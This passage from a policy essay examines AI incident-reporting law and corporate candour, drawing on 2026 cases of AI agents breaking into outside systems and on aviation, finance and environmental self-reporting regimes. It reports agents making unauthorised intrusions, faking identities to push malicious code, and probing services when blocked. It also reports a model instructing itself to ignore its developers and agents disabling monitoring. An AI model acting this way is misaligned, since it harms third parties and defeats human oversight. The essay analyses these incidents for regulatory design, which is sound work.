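A company can tell far more easily whether its agent has left a test environment than whether catastrophic risk has risen. LawAI would pair the list with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not protect itself by failing to look for them. This duty would address one of Willison's two explanations for RubyGems.

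LawAI would also let the Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of incident by regulation, compel records and testimony, and warn other developers confidentially. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years. The duty to report would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, whereas SB 53 currently covers only those above its computing threshold. A developer should not have to calculate how much computing went into training a model before deciding whether to report a break-in. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's internal model in the Hugging Face attack exceeded the threshold.

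### Reporting more than the definition requires

If legislators adopted all of these amendments, a duty of good faith would add less, but it would still matter for events that no list anticipated. One example is the German wiki episode, which The Next Web accepts, as OpenAI argues, fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. The law probably allowed the company to say nothing. But 18,000 unsupervised posts on somebody else's website are evidence that a developer's monitoring is not working, and a regulator deciding which companies to examine would want to know about them. Under a good-faith standard, the lack of a matching category would justify sending a short note instead of a formal report, but not staying silent.

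Good faith would also change when a developer has to report. OpenAI waited to contact Services Australia because it wanted to give a complete account. That is a natural instinct, but the agency had a vulnerable server throughout the delay. By 12 August the company could have told the agency in a few lines which portal its agent had entered, roughly when, and whom to call, then followed up with the evidence in September.

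Early reports are sometimes wrong, so developers need some protection for honest mistakes. SB 53 already protects statements about catastrophic risk if they are reasonable and made in good faith. A similar rule for incidents could let a developer label a first notice as preliminary and correct it later without penalty. The rule should not protect a company that labels every notice preliminary and never sends a final version.

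Article 55 and SB 53 require developers to report to public authorities, but neither requires them to warn the victim. The agents tried to use a flaw that nobody at RubyGems knew about. The RubyGems team fixed it in July, after someone had found it independently. If OpenAI had noticed the attack in May and told RubyGems what its agents had found, the team could have fixed the flaw about two months earlier. *Bail* gives a similar reason for a warning, because Hydro-Québec also held technical findings that the other side badly needed and could not easily obtain.

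A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Under the German data-room ruling, the test is whether the seller could justifiably expect the buyer to notice the information, and a court could apply the same test to an email to a public inbox. OpenAI has a partial answer, because Services Australia had set up that inbox for reports of security flaws, and according to Bot Mutiny the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September. But a developer whose own agent has broken into a government system knows more than a member of the public with a tip, so it should also telephone the national cybersecurity agency.

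OpenAI has since shown that a developer can warn victims on a large scale. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). However, Ruberry's *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (2026) describes the company's growing legal exposure after it sent the warnings. A lawyer at another developer could easily conclude from this that it is safer not to look too hard for victims.

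After the first notice, the regulator needs to learn the cause and what the developer has changed. The Code already handles this fairly well by having signatories update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. California could copy those intervals without a general standard.

### Near misses

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran an evaluation in late July with internet access deliberately switched on. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Some agents created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, so the code did no damage.

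If the maintainer had been busier or more trusting, the same behaviour could have compromised every program that used the project. The maintainer's caution and refusal prevented this, but the behaviour is equally informative about the models whether or not it causes harm. A law that applies only after harm occurs would not cover the incident.

Near misses can also reveal a pattern before it leads to a more serious incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that, as early as March, agents with ordinary research tasks had probed public data providers for weaknesses when they could not get the data normally. An agent did much the same to the Medicare portal three months later. Earlier reports might not have prevented the breach, but a regulator that had received several from different companies might have asked all of them to check how their agents handled blocked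 requests.

Current rules seldom capture near misses. Under the EU's Code, they matter mainly as supporting information in a report about a serious incident, so a developer with many near misses but no serious incident may have nothing to file. LawAI's California proposal goes further. It would require developers to report near misses and anything else that they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers this fair to companies because a duty that depends on a developer's own opinion can hardly surprise it.

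That is close to a test of subjective good faith and shares its usual weakness. A company whose managers sincerely regard sandbox escapes as routine would owe no report under the catch-all. An objective test would depend on whether a careful developer would have considered the event important. It would be less predictable, so official guidance would have to include examples, such as an agent that obtained working credentials for an outside system but did not use them.

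If each failure needed its own report, a broad duty would also produce too many reports for an office with a few dozen staff to read. Agents fail in minor ways constantly, and OpenAI's search for past incidents covered billions of runs. Developers could instead submit monthly counts and brief descriptions of minor events, and report an event individually only if the agent reached a real outside system, deceived its supervisors, or stopped only because of luck or an outsider's intervention.

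### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing misalignment, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six new cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the process. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams, which assign it to one of three tracks. The company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally include complex cases involving third parties, take longer.

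The framework has some features that good faith would call for. It favours disclosure even when the company is unsure how significant a case is, and it covers behaviour that no law requires OpenAI to report. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Employees whose colleagues overrule them can appeal to senior leadership. One of the six cases involved an unreleased model that had written instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers. SB 53's definition might or might not cover such an event.

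The framework's main weakness is that its slowest track applies to the cases other people most need to know about. OpenAI could have put both the Medicare and RubyGems cases on that track, taken months to publish them, and still met its own targets. The framework also concerns publication, so it doesn't replace a confidential report to a regulator or a call to the victim. And a deadline can't help with an incident the company hasn't noticed. The oldest of the six cases dated from the previous October.

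The Medicare breach shows how much the deadlines differ. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, so the table counts each deadline from that day, as if every standard had applied.

| Standard | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Good-faith duty with a three-day guideline | 15 August | The regulator and Services Australia |
| Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach (five days) | 17 August | The AI Office |
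| SB 53, critical safety incident (15 days) | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| OpenAI's target after a minor investigation (12 business days) | 28 August | The public |
| OpenAI's track for larger investigations | No fixed date | The public |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | Services Australia |

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide disclosure standard existed. The Next Web had objected to an earlier version of this claim because OpenAI had already signed the EU's Code, which sets deadlines. Chen and The Next Web are both partly right, because the Code covers security breaches and serious harm but not misalignment that causes neither. A regulator could reasonably adopt OpenAI's first two deadlines and add a short one for third-party cases.

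OpenAI can also change or drop the framework. But if it keeps the framework in force and misses its targets without saying so, the Swiss wrestling case would support holding OpenAI to the published procedure, at least for the benefit of someone who had relied on that procedure.

### How aviation gets people to report

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

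The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total.

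A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of what went wrong. Analysts may call the sender for more detail. They then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the sender as proof of filing, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If several reports point to the same hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the people who can fix it.

The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record a finding against the pilot. However, it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence, the pilot reported it within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it, and the pilot had not been found in violation during the previous five years.

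LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI, or a softer version in which the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. Under the Code, a report is already not an admission of wrongdoing. But the AI Office can still use the facts in the report to open a case, so a company worried about enforcement gains little from this protection.

The aviation system would need some changes to work for AI developers. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but readers would still recognise OpenAI if its name were removed from an account of some 700 agents attacking Hugging Face. A safe harbour for developers would therefore have to rely more on limiting punishment than on anonymity. Confidential reporting would work better for individual employees, who could tell a neutral body about a near miss that their managers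 had decided not to report.

The protection should also be limited to fines. If an agent shuts down a dentist's computers, the dentist should not have to pay for the damage because the developer reported it promptly. A legislature worried about how lawsuits affect reporting could bar claimants from using the report as evidence but still let them obtain logs and other records that would have existed without it. Developers would then have less reason to write guarded reports, and claimants could still find out what happened.

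### Immunity and repeat offenders

Under another FAA programme, an airline that promptly discloses its own violation and fixes the cause can usually avoid a fine. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for fuselage cracks. It kept flying the planes, several of which turned out to have cracks, for days after it discovered the problem, and the FAA supervisor who oversaw its maintenance knew it was doing so.

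The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA office overseeing Southwest had become too close to the airline. The office had repeatedly let Southwest close cases by disclosing violations of safety directives, without making sure that the airline fixed the underlying problem. After two inspectors complained and Congress took an interest, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

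A frontier developer could use a safe harbour the same way, by reporting each escape promptly and carrying on with the same tests. This is a serious objection, particularly because an AI regulator with few experts would depend heavily on the companies' explanations. The pilots' programme suggests a remedy, since it doesn't waive the penalty for someone who has committed a violation in the past five years. For a company that runs billions of tests, losing protection for five years after any violation would be too harsh and would discourage reporting. A better rule would remove the protection if an earlier incident had the same cause and the developer had failed to fix that cause by an agreed date.

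Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have lost its protection for the Medicare breach, because it waited about four weeks after documenting the breach to report it. It could not have claimed protection for the RubyGems attack either, since outsiders exposed that first. The Hugging Face attack is harder to judge. OpenAI reported it fairly quickly, but staff had noticed suspicious activity in late June, and the company had resumed its cyber evaluations after the agents crashed an internal server. An investigator would have to decide whether those events were a warning that OpenAI should have acted on, which is difficult without the company's internal records.

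## How does adversarial compliance differ, and does cooperation bring more candour?

Adversarial compliance means obeying the letter of a rule while giving the regulator only what it can compel, which can leave it poorly informed. Suppose California asks a developer to list every case in 2026 in which its agents gained unauthorised access to an outside system. The developer knows of 12 such cases, and of 30 more in which agents tried and failed. Lawyers taking an adversarial approach would send the list on the last permitted day, redact whatever they could justify, and leave out the 30 failures because the state asked only about access. A company acting in good faith would mention the failures too, because it can easily see that they bear on the state's reason for asking.

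Neither answer is false, and the narrow one may be lawful. But under adversarial compliance, the regulator suffers the consequences of every badly drafted question. It responds by writing longer questions, which the company's lawyers then read more narrowly.

### Fighting the regulator and outwitting the rule

Robert Kagan, a political scientist at Berkeley, called the American version of this relationship adversarial legalism. It means making policy, carrying it out and settling disputes through "party-and-lawyer-dominated legal contestation", a phrase quoted in *The Same Only Different*, an essay on his work. In *Adversarial Legalism*, Kagan (2001) argued that Americans use lawsuits and legal threats more often than people in other rich countries, and that they have more complicated laws and more severe penalties. In such a system, it is rational for a company to have lawyers check each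 letter to an agency. Kagan also saw some good in the system, because it lets outsiders challenge companies and officials who would otherwise ignore them.

Doreen McBarnet, a British sociologist of law, studied a different habit, which she called creative compliance, in which a company uses the wording of a rule to defeat the rule's purpose. She and Christopher Whelan described how British companies in the 1980s set up businesses that they controlled but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary, which let them leave those businesses' debts off their group balance sheets. Parliament widened the definition in 1989, and accountants looked for new gaps.

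In creative compliance, a company keeps its conduct outside a rule, whereas in adversarial compliance it accepts that the rule applies but limits what the regulator learns. A developer could do both. It could sell only software written by its best model, rather than access to the model, which would probably exempt it from publishing a transparency report under SB 53, and then describe the model vaguely in its confidential summaries.

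An open standard such as good faith leaves companies fewer definitions to exploit, but McBarnet and Whelan doubted that this advantage would last. They expected companies to demand detailed guidance on any broad principle, and then to treat the guidance as a new set of rules to exploit. AI developers could treat official guidance on a good-faith duty the same way unless it stated clearly that its examples were not exhaustive.

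### The same company in different countries

How countries regulate is hard to compare because their companies differ as well as their laws. *Regulatory Encounters* (Kagan and Axelrad, 2000) reduced this problem with ten case studies, each comparing one multinational's experience in the United States with its experience under similar rules in Japan, Canada, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands or the European Union. Two chapters compared American and Japanese controls on industrial waste and effluent, and another compared how the United States, Britain and the Netherlands handled contaminated factory sites. Others covered topics such as debt collection, employees' rights and patents. The researchers recorded both what the law required and what precautions each company actually took in each country.

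According to the publisher's summary of *Regulatory Encounters*, the American approach cost companies more and delayed them longer, often without protecting the public any better. This is evidence that a combative system is not necessarily safer. But the study covers only ten cases, and large multinationals with reputations to protect may behave better under light supervision than other companies would. Kagan and Axelrad studied costs, delays and precautions but did not measure how much the companies told their regulators, so their comparison cannot show that a gentler system would produce more candour.

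### California's complaint against OpenAI

The clearest accusation of adversarial compliance against an AI developer is in the complaint that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November 2026. Most of it concerns the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's safeguards, but part concerns how the company treated his investigators. His office alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The office says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms.

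Bonta makes these allegations on information and belief, meaning he has reason to think them true but has not yet proved them. His two main legal claims are that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its practices are a public nuisance. He wants a court order against the practices, restitution for people who lost money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

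Neither claim depends on a general duty to cooperate with an investigation. The alleged stonewalling may help Bonta persuade a judge that OpenAI will not change without a court order, but it is probably not a separate violation of either law he relies on. If a statute had imposed a duty of candour, he could have sued over the uninformative answers themselves.

OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He described the company's response to the attack as extensive and transparent, pointing to its technical report, an independent report it commissioned, and its new framework for identifying misaligned agents. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. In his published statement, he did not address the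 redactions or the incidents that Bonta says are missing.

OpenAI may have held back for legitimate reasons. One of Bonta's subpoenas was only seven weeks old when he sued, and companies often answer large requests in stages after negotiating their scope. The documents may contain security details that would help an attacker, or confidential information about the organisations the agents entered. OpenAI may also not have a reliable list of its own incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing.

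Legal privilege is another reason. Lawyers usually direct a company's inquiry into a serious incident so that their advice and much of their analysis stay confidential. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeal court held that a company had lost this protection for an internal report by sharing it with federal investigators, so private claimants could obtain it too. OpenAI faces lawsuits from several other states and from individuals, so its lawyers would have good reason to worry about handing over a candid internal analysis. But privilege does not protect the underlying facts. OpenAI could withhold its lawyers' memo on an incident and still tell the state when the incident happened, which systems the agents reached and what damage they did.

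Bonta also used information that OpenAI had volunteered. According to Boone, Bonta cited the company's October report that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. An attorney general can hardly ignore published evidence, but other developers may publish less after seeing OpenAI's disclosures used this way.

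Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One said they had been OpenAI's contact for two outside groups reviewing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust. A company is entitled to control who receives its confidential information, and outsiders cannot tell what the employees shared. Even so, the dismissals could make the remaining staff more cautious with evaluators.

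### The federal subpoenas

On 14 October, about a month before California sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and for marketing material, because it can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. It also planned to compel senior executives to testify and to send demands to other AI organisations.

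Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, adds that the FTC confirmed the subpoenas and that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Reports at the time included no statement from Anthropic. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the documents the companies have sent in reply are not public.

The federal government has given AI developers mixed signals about candour. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up. According to Curi, the group announced the week before the subpoenas that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. Ferguson helps lead a group that requires prompt reports while running an agency that gathers evidence for possible lawsuits. Pilots can send their reports to NASA instead of the FAA, but AI developers have no such neutral recipient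 in the federal government.

### How Boeing misled its regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a company can move from answering regulators narrowly to deceiving them. The aircraft had software, called MCAS, that could automatically push its nose down. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Engineers later extended it to much lower speeds, including the speeds flown soon after take-off and before landing.

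The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed did not know about this change. Boeing had a strong interest in keeping the training light, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator time. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed in a simulator that MCAS was working at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Neither of them corrected the statement. The FAA group left MCAS out of its training report, and the aircraft's manuals did not explain it to airline pilots. MCAS contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019.

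In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group through half-truths and omissions. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. A Texas jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022. The prosecutors gave Boeing only partial credit for cooperating, because its response had frustrated their investigation for the first six months.

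As in *Callow*, Boeing's wrong was to let one part of the FAA rely on its first description of MCAS after that description had stopped being true. Other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the change. An AI developer could make the same mistake by describing a model accurately to one authority while another relies on an older description. A duty to correct should therefore extend to every authority that received the original statement.

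The case also counts against assuming that cooperation brings candour. The FAA trusted Boeing's own employees to do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. This cooperation gave Boeing many opportunities to be candid, but it also meant that fewer outsiders checked what the company said.

### Persuade first, punish later

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite tried to combine trust with enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They built on work by the political scientist John Scholz, who had described regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single encounter, a company gains by evading the rules while its regulator is lenient, and a regulator gains by punishing strictly while the company cooperates. If each expects the worst of the other, the company evades and the regulator punishes strictly, although both would have done better with cooperation and leniency. Cooperation can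 become the better choice when they expect to deal with each other for years, because either can retaliate later.

Ayres and Braithwaite therefore advised regulators to begin with persuasion. If a company takes advantage of this, the regulator should move up what they called an enforcement pyramid, from a warning letter to a civil fine, then to criminal charges, and then to suspending or revoking the company's licence. It should move back down once the company cooperates again. They thought that regulators with severe powers could speak softly because everyone knew what might follow. They also wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator, so that an agency that had grown too close to an industry could not overlook the industry's failings.

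The European Commission comes fairly close to this with AI, since it starts with informal talks and can eventually fine a company or recall its model. California's pyramid is less complete. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the state has no licence to revoke, and its Office of Emergency Services has little power to ask follow-up questions. That may be one reason Bonta turned to older, broader laws.

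### When does disclosure pay?

A simple repeated game shows what this strategy requires. Suppose a developer decides every quarter whether to disclose what it has learned about its models' dangers. Disclosing earns it a payoff of 3. Concealing earns it 5 while nobody finds out, because it avoids delays and awkward questions. If the regulator catches the developer concealing, the developer earns 1 in every later quarter. Its discount factor is 0.9, which means it values a gain next quarter at 0.9 times the same gain now.

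A company that always discloses receives 3 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9² and so on, which adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. By the same formula, earning 1 forever is worth 10. Let V be the value of concealing and p the probability of detection each quarter. The concealing company earns 5 now. By next quarter, either the regulator has caught it, leaving it with 10, or it is back where it started, with V:

V = 5 + 0.9 × [10p + (1 − p)V]

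Collecting the terms in V gives V = (5 + 9p) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9p). Disclosing is at least as good as concealing if V is no more than 30, or 5 + 9p ≤ 3 + 27p. So p must be at least one in nine. At one in nine, concealing is worth 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30, the same as disclosing.

Even at those odds, a company would have about a 62% chance of hiding something for a full year. The answer is also sensitive to the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

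| Changed assumption | Detection probability needed each quarter |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| The discount factor is 0.8 | 25% |
| The discount factor is 0.5 | 100% |
| Disclosing earns 2 instead of 3 | 33% |
| The punishment ends after five quarters, and the company then earns 3 again | 27% |

The discount factor may be the biggest problem for AI. Executives who believe the next year will decide who leads the industry have little reason to care about their standing with a regulator five years from now. At a discount factor of 0.5, the regulator would have to catch every concealment immediately.

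Companies gain less from volunteering information if officials and claimants use it against them. If the reward for disclosing falls from 3 to 2, the regulator has to catch three times as many concealments to keep disclosure worthwhile. This is the strongest argument for a safe harbour, and it does not depend on companies having good intentions.

The last row shows a tension in responsive regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to forgive companies that reform, but a short punishment deters less. With these numbers, a punishment lasting one quarter would not deter concealment even if detection were certain. A regulator could resolve this by resuming friendly relations quickly while continuing to inspect the company more often for several years.

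The game assumes that the company knows what its AI models have done, always has something to hide, cares only about average earnings, and faces the same odds every quarter. Real developers often learn about incidents from outsiders, as OpenAI says it did from Hugging Face. The payoffs are also invented, so one in nine is an illustration rather than a target for regulators. The game is more useful for showing which changes make candour profitable.

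### What happened when factories reported themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a version of this bargain since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, it reduces or waives penalties for a company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Almost 3,500 facilities reported themselves between 1997 and 2003.

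Fear of detection seems to have encouraged companies to report themselves. In *Coerced Confessions*, Toffel and Short (2008) found that facilities were more likely to do so if the EPA had recently inspected or prosecuted them, or had singled them out for extra scrutiny. The game predicts this, since all three make detection seem more likely. Toffel and Short (2007) reached the same conclusion from the few earlier studies in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, although not every analysis of the policy has found the link.

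It is harder to tell whether companies that report themselves also behave better afterwards. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared 688 facilities that reported themselves with similar ones that did not, in a total sample of 19,986. They matched facilities exactly by industry and by their records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years, then compared how the two groups changed over up to five years.

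After reporting themselves, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than expected from the comparison group. That is about 0.35 fewer a year, from an earlier average of 1.7. Inspectors also visited them 17% less often, though the EPA had not promised this reward. Some officials were still suspicious, and a former EPA lawyer told the researchers that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a red flag.

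The results depended on a facility's recent record. Among facilities with clean records, those that reported themselves had 23% fewer releases and 23% fewer inspections than those that did not. Among facilities with recent violations, those that reported themselves had only 7% fewer releases, which could easily have been chance, and there was no sign that they were inspected less. Self-reporting was therefore useful evidence of good behaviour mainly when a company already behaved well.

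These results are fairly strong for a study that could not assign companies at random, but the facilities reported their own accidental releases, so the figures depend partly on their honesty. Managers who reported violations may also have been more conscientious in ways that the matching missed. Toffel and Short tested whether disclosure predicts better conduct, not whether friendlier regulators receive more disclosures.

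The kind of violation companies reported is a bigger concern. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* describes research by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico on every case filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999. More than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. Such violations can be serious, since an unreported chemical can be dangerous, but companies seem to have disclosed mostly what they could admit with little consequence. An AI developer offered similar terms might promptly report a late form but keep quiet about an alarming test result, because it has much more to gain by concealing the result.

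More generous legal protection for companies that audit themselves does not necessarily reduce pollution. Guerrero and Innes used industry data from 1989 to 2003 to study state laws that protected companies' internal environmental audits. Keeping the audits confidential, or giving companies limited immunity for what they found, tended to reduce pollution. Sweeping immunity tended to increase it, because companies then had less reason to prevent violations.

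Short also found that companies that promise to police themselves comply better only under certain conditions, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*. In a 2010 article, she and Toffel reported that companies were more likely to keep such promises if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if the companies had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. For AI, that would mean checking every frontier developer frequently and threatening a company only after it failed to cooperate. The comparison is imperfect, because an inspector can measure a factory's emissions far more easily than what a frontier model can do.

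### Is it a matter of legal culture?

A general duty of good faith is not enough to keep companies honest with regulators when cheating is profitable and hard to detect. Volkswagen deceived its own approval authority for years, although German law has a strong tradition of good faith (*Treu und Glauben*). Boeing did much the same to the FAA under American law. If legal culture largely determined candour, companies from countries with such a tradition should deceive their regulators less, but two scandals are too few to show how honest German or American companies are on average.

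Companies also behave differently within the same legal culture. Parrillo (2025), in *Why Do Some U.S. Industries Sue Their Regulator Routinely*, accepts that American business is unusually combative but points out that some industries hardly ever sue their regulators. At least some of this difference is probably because certain companies constantly need approvals that an agency can grant or delay, which makes suing it too risky. Frontier developers do not yet depend on regulators in that way, in the United States or in Europe.

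OpenAI's conduct in 2026 allows a rough version of Kagan and Axelrad's comparison, with one company facing two systems. Officials found its answers inadequate both in Brussels, where it had volunteered documents, and in California, where it was responding to subpoenas. The AI Office has been more patient so far, but nothing public suggests that it has received fuller answers as a result. The comparison is weak because the two authorities asked different questions and neither has published the replies. If the AI Office did receive fuller answers, that could also be because European law lets it fine a company for incomplete ones.

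## Have general duties of candour worked in other fields?

British finance, English health care and American nuclear power all have general duties of candour, which require people to volunteer relevant information, including bad news. In finance and nuclear power, where companies need a licence and officials watch them fairly closely, regulators have used these duties to punish serious failures. It is much harder to tell whether the duties have made anyone more candid, because most of the evidence consists of penalties.

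### Principle 11

The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds authorised financial firms to a short list of principles. Principle 11 requires a firm to deal with its regulators openly and cooperatively, and to disclose anything about itself "of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice". This test is objective, so a firm can breach it even if it sincerely believes that the regulator would not be interested.

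Goldman Sachs did not tell its UK regulator that one of its employees, Fabrice Tourre, faced possible enforcement action in the United States. Tourre had worked in New York on Abacus, an investment linked to American home loans, and later moved to London. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the predecessor of the Financial Conduct Authority, approved him to deal with customers there. In September 2009, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) notified him that they planned to recommend action against him for serious violations of securities law. Some senior managers in London knew, but none told the London compliance department. The FSA found out on 16 April 2010, when the SEC publicly sued Tourre and Goldman.

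According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2010), Goldman's London company had to pay £17.5 million, reduced from £25 million because it settled early. The FSA accepted that Goldman had not deliberately withheld anything. The fine also covered poor internal controls, so it doesn't show how much Goldman would have paid for the non-disclosure alone. An AI developer could easily have the same problem if its safety team in San Francisco knew that a model had escaped from a test but the staff who deal with the AI Office in Brussels did not.

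The insurer Prudential, by contrast, deliberately waited. In early 2010 it was negotiating to buy AIA, the Asian business of the American insurer AIG, for $35.5 billion. It planned to raise £14.5 billion of this by selling new shares to its existing shareholders, which would have been the largest such sale in British history. Its directors feared a leak and thought it might come from the FSA.

On 12 February, Prudential's chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, and another director met the FSA for an annual discussion of the group's strategy. Officials asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and plans to raise money, and the two men discussed Asia at length without mentioning AIA. Five days later, Prudential's board heard that its largest shareholder knew about the deal and supported it. The FSA learned of the deal only on 27 February, after the media had reported a rumour.

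The FSA fined Prudential's main British insurer £16 million under Principle 11. It also fined the parent company £14 million under a similar principle for listed companies, and censured Thiam. Principle 11 did not require the regulator to show that any answer was false, so a similar rule could apply to a developer that kept quiet about an unreleased model.

### How the standard became predictable

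Prudential objected that Principle 11 was too vague to justify a fine. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2013), the company argued that a firm must be able to predict whether its conduct will break the rules. It also cited the FSA's own guidance that firms should raise a matter before making any commitments, and Prudential had not yet made any.

The FSA answered that its guidance only gave examples of a broader duty. Prudential thought it had to disclose the deal only once it was likely to happen, but the FSA said the possible effect on the financial system mattered just as much. So a firm may have to disclose an uncertain event if the consequences would be very large. That reasoning suits dangerous AI capabilities well, because a developer often cannot say whether a model has crossed a threshold but can say how serious crossing it would be.

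The FSA also accepted two limits on its power. It would not find a breach where its guidance suggested the conduct was acceptable, and it could hold a firm liable only if the firm should reasonably have realised it had to disclose. These limits meet much of Goode's objection that businesses need predictable rules. However, the FSA was judging its own principle. No judge ruled on whether the principle was too vague, because Prudential withdrew its referral to an independent tribunal when it settled.

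The FCA now gives firms a long list of things they should report, including new types of product, major outsourcing and significant failures of internal controls. In June 2026 it added numerical thresholds. For instance, a firm should tell the FCA about circumstances that it thinks may harm at least 40% of a product's customers or cost two or more consumers over £10,000 each. The firm should also report a problem that may require it to pay £10 million in compensation, or half its annual revenue from the product if that is less.

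Firms cannot treat these figures as the whole duty, because the guidance introduces the list with "includes, but is not limited to". This is a reasonable answer to McBarnet and Whelan's fear that companies would treat guidance as a new set of rules to exploit. An AI regulator could do the same by listing events such as an agent entering an outside system, or a new model doing far better than any public model on a hacking test, and keeping the general duty for anything the list missed.

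The FCA published its numerical thresholds almost 25 years after Principle 11 took effect in 2001, and after supervising tens of thousands of firms. A regulator with only a few frontier developers to supervise could not wait that long. It would need to publish examples at the start, using incidents that have already happened.

### Recent cases

In the most recent case, on 25 August 2026, the FCA fined Denisz Nagy £324,800 and banned him from working in financial services. Nagy had been chief executive of Dolfin, a wealth manager whose clients included foreigners seeking British investor visas. The rules required visa applicants to invest £2 million of their own money, but most clients of one Dolfin scheme paid a £400,000 fee instead. The FCA says the scheme helped at least 99 people get visas.

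According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2026), Nagy deliberately left out the scheme when officials asked about Dolfin's visa business in late 2019. He then gave an immigration lawyer incomplete information to obtain favourable legal advice that Dolfin could show the FCA. The FCA also found that he was reckless or negligent in failing to make sure Dolfin reported the scheme as a risky new service, as Principle 11 required. Nagy agreed to settle, although he has maintained that the scheme was a genuine business.

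The episode with the lawyer is a warning for AI. A developer could hire respected outside reviewers, show them only its more reassuring test results, and send the regulator the reviewers' favourable report. A duty of candour should therefore cover what a company tells its reviewers if it plans to rely on their conclusions.

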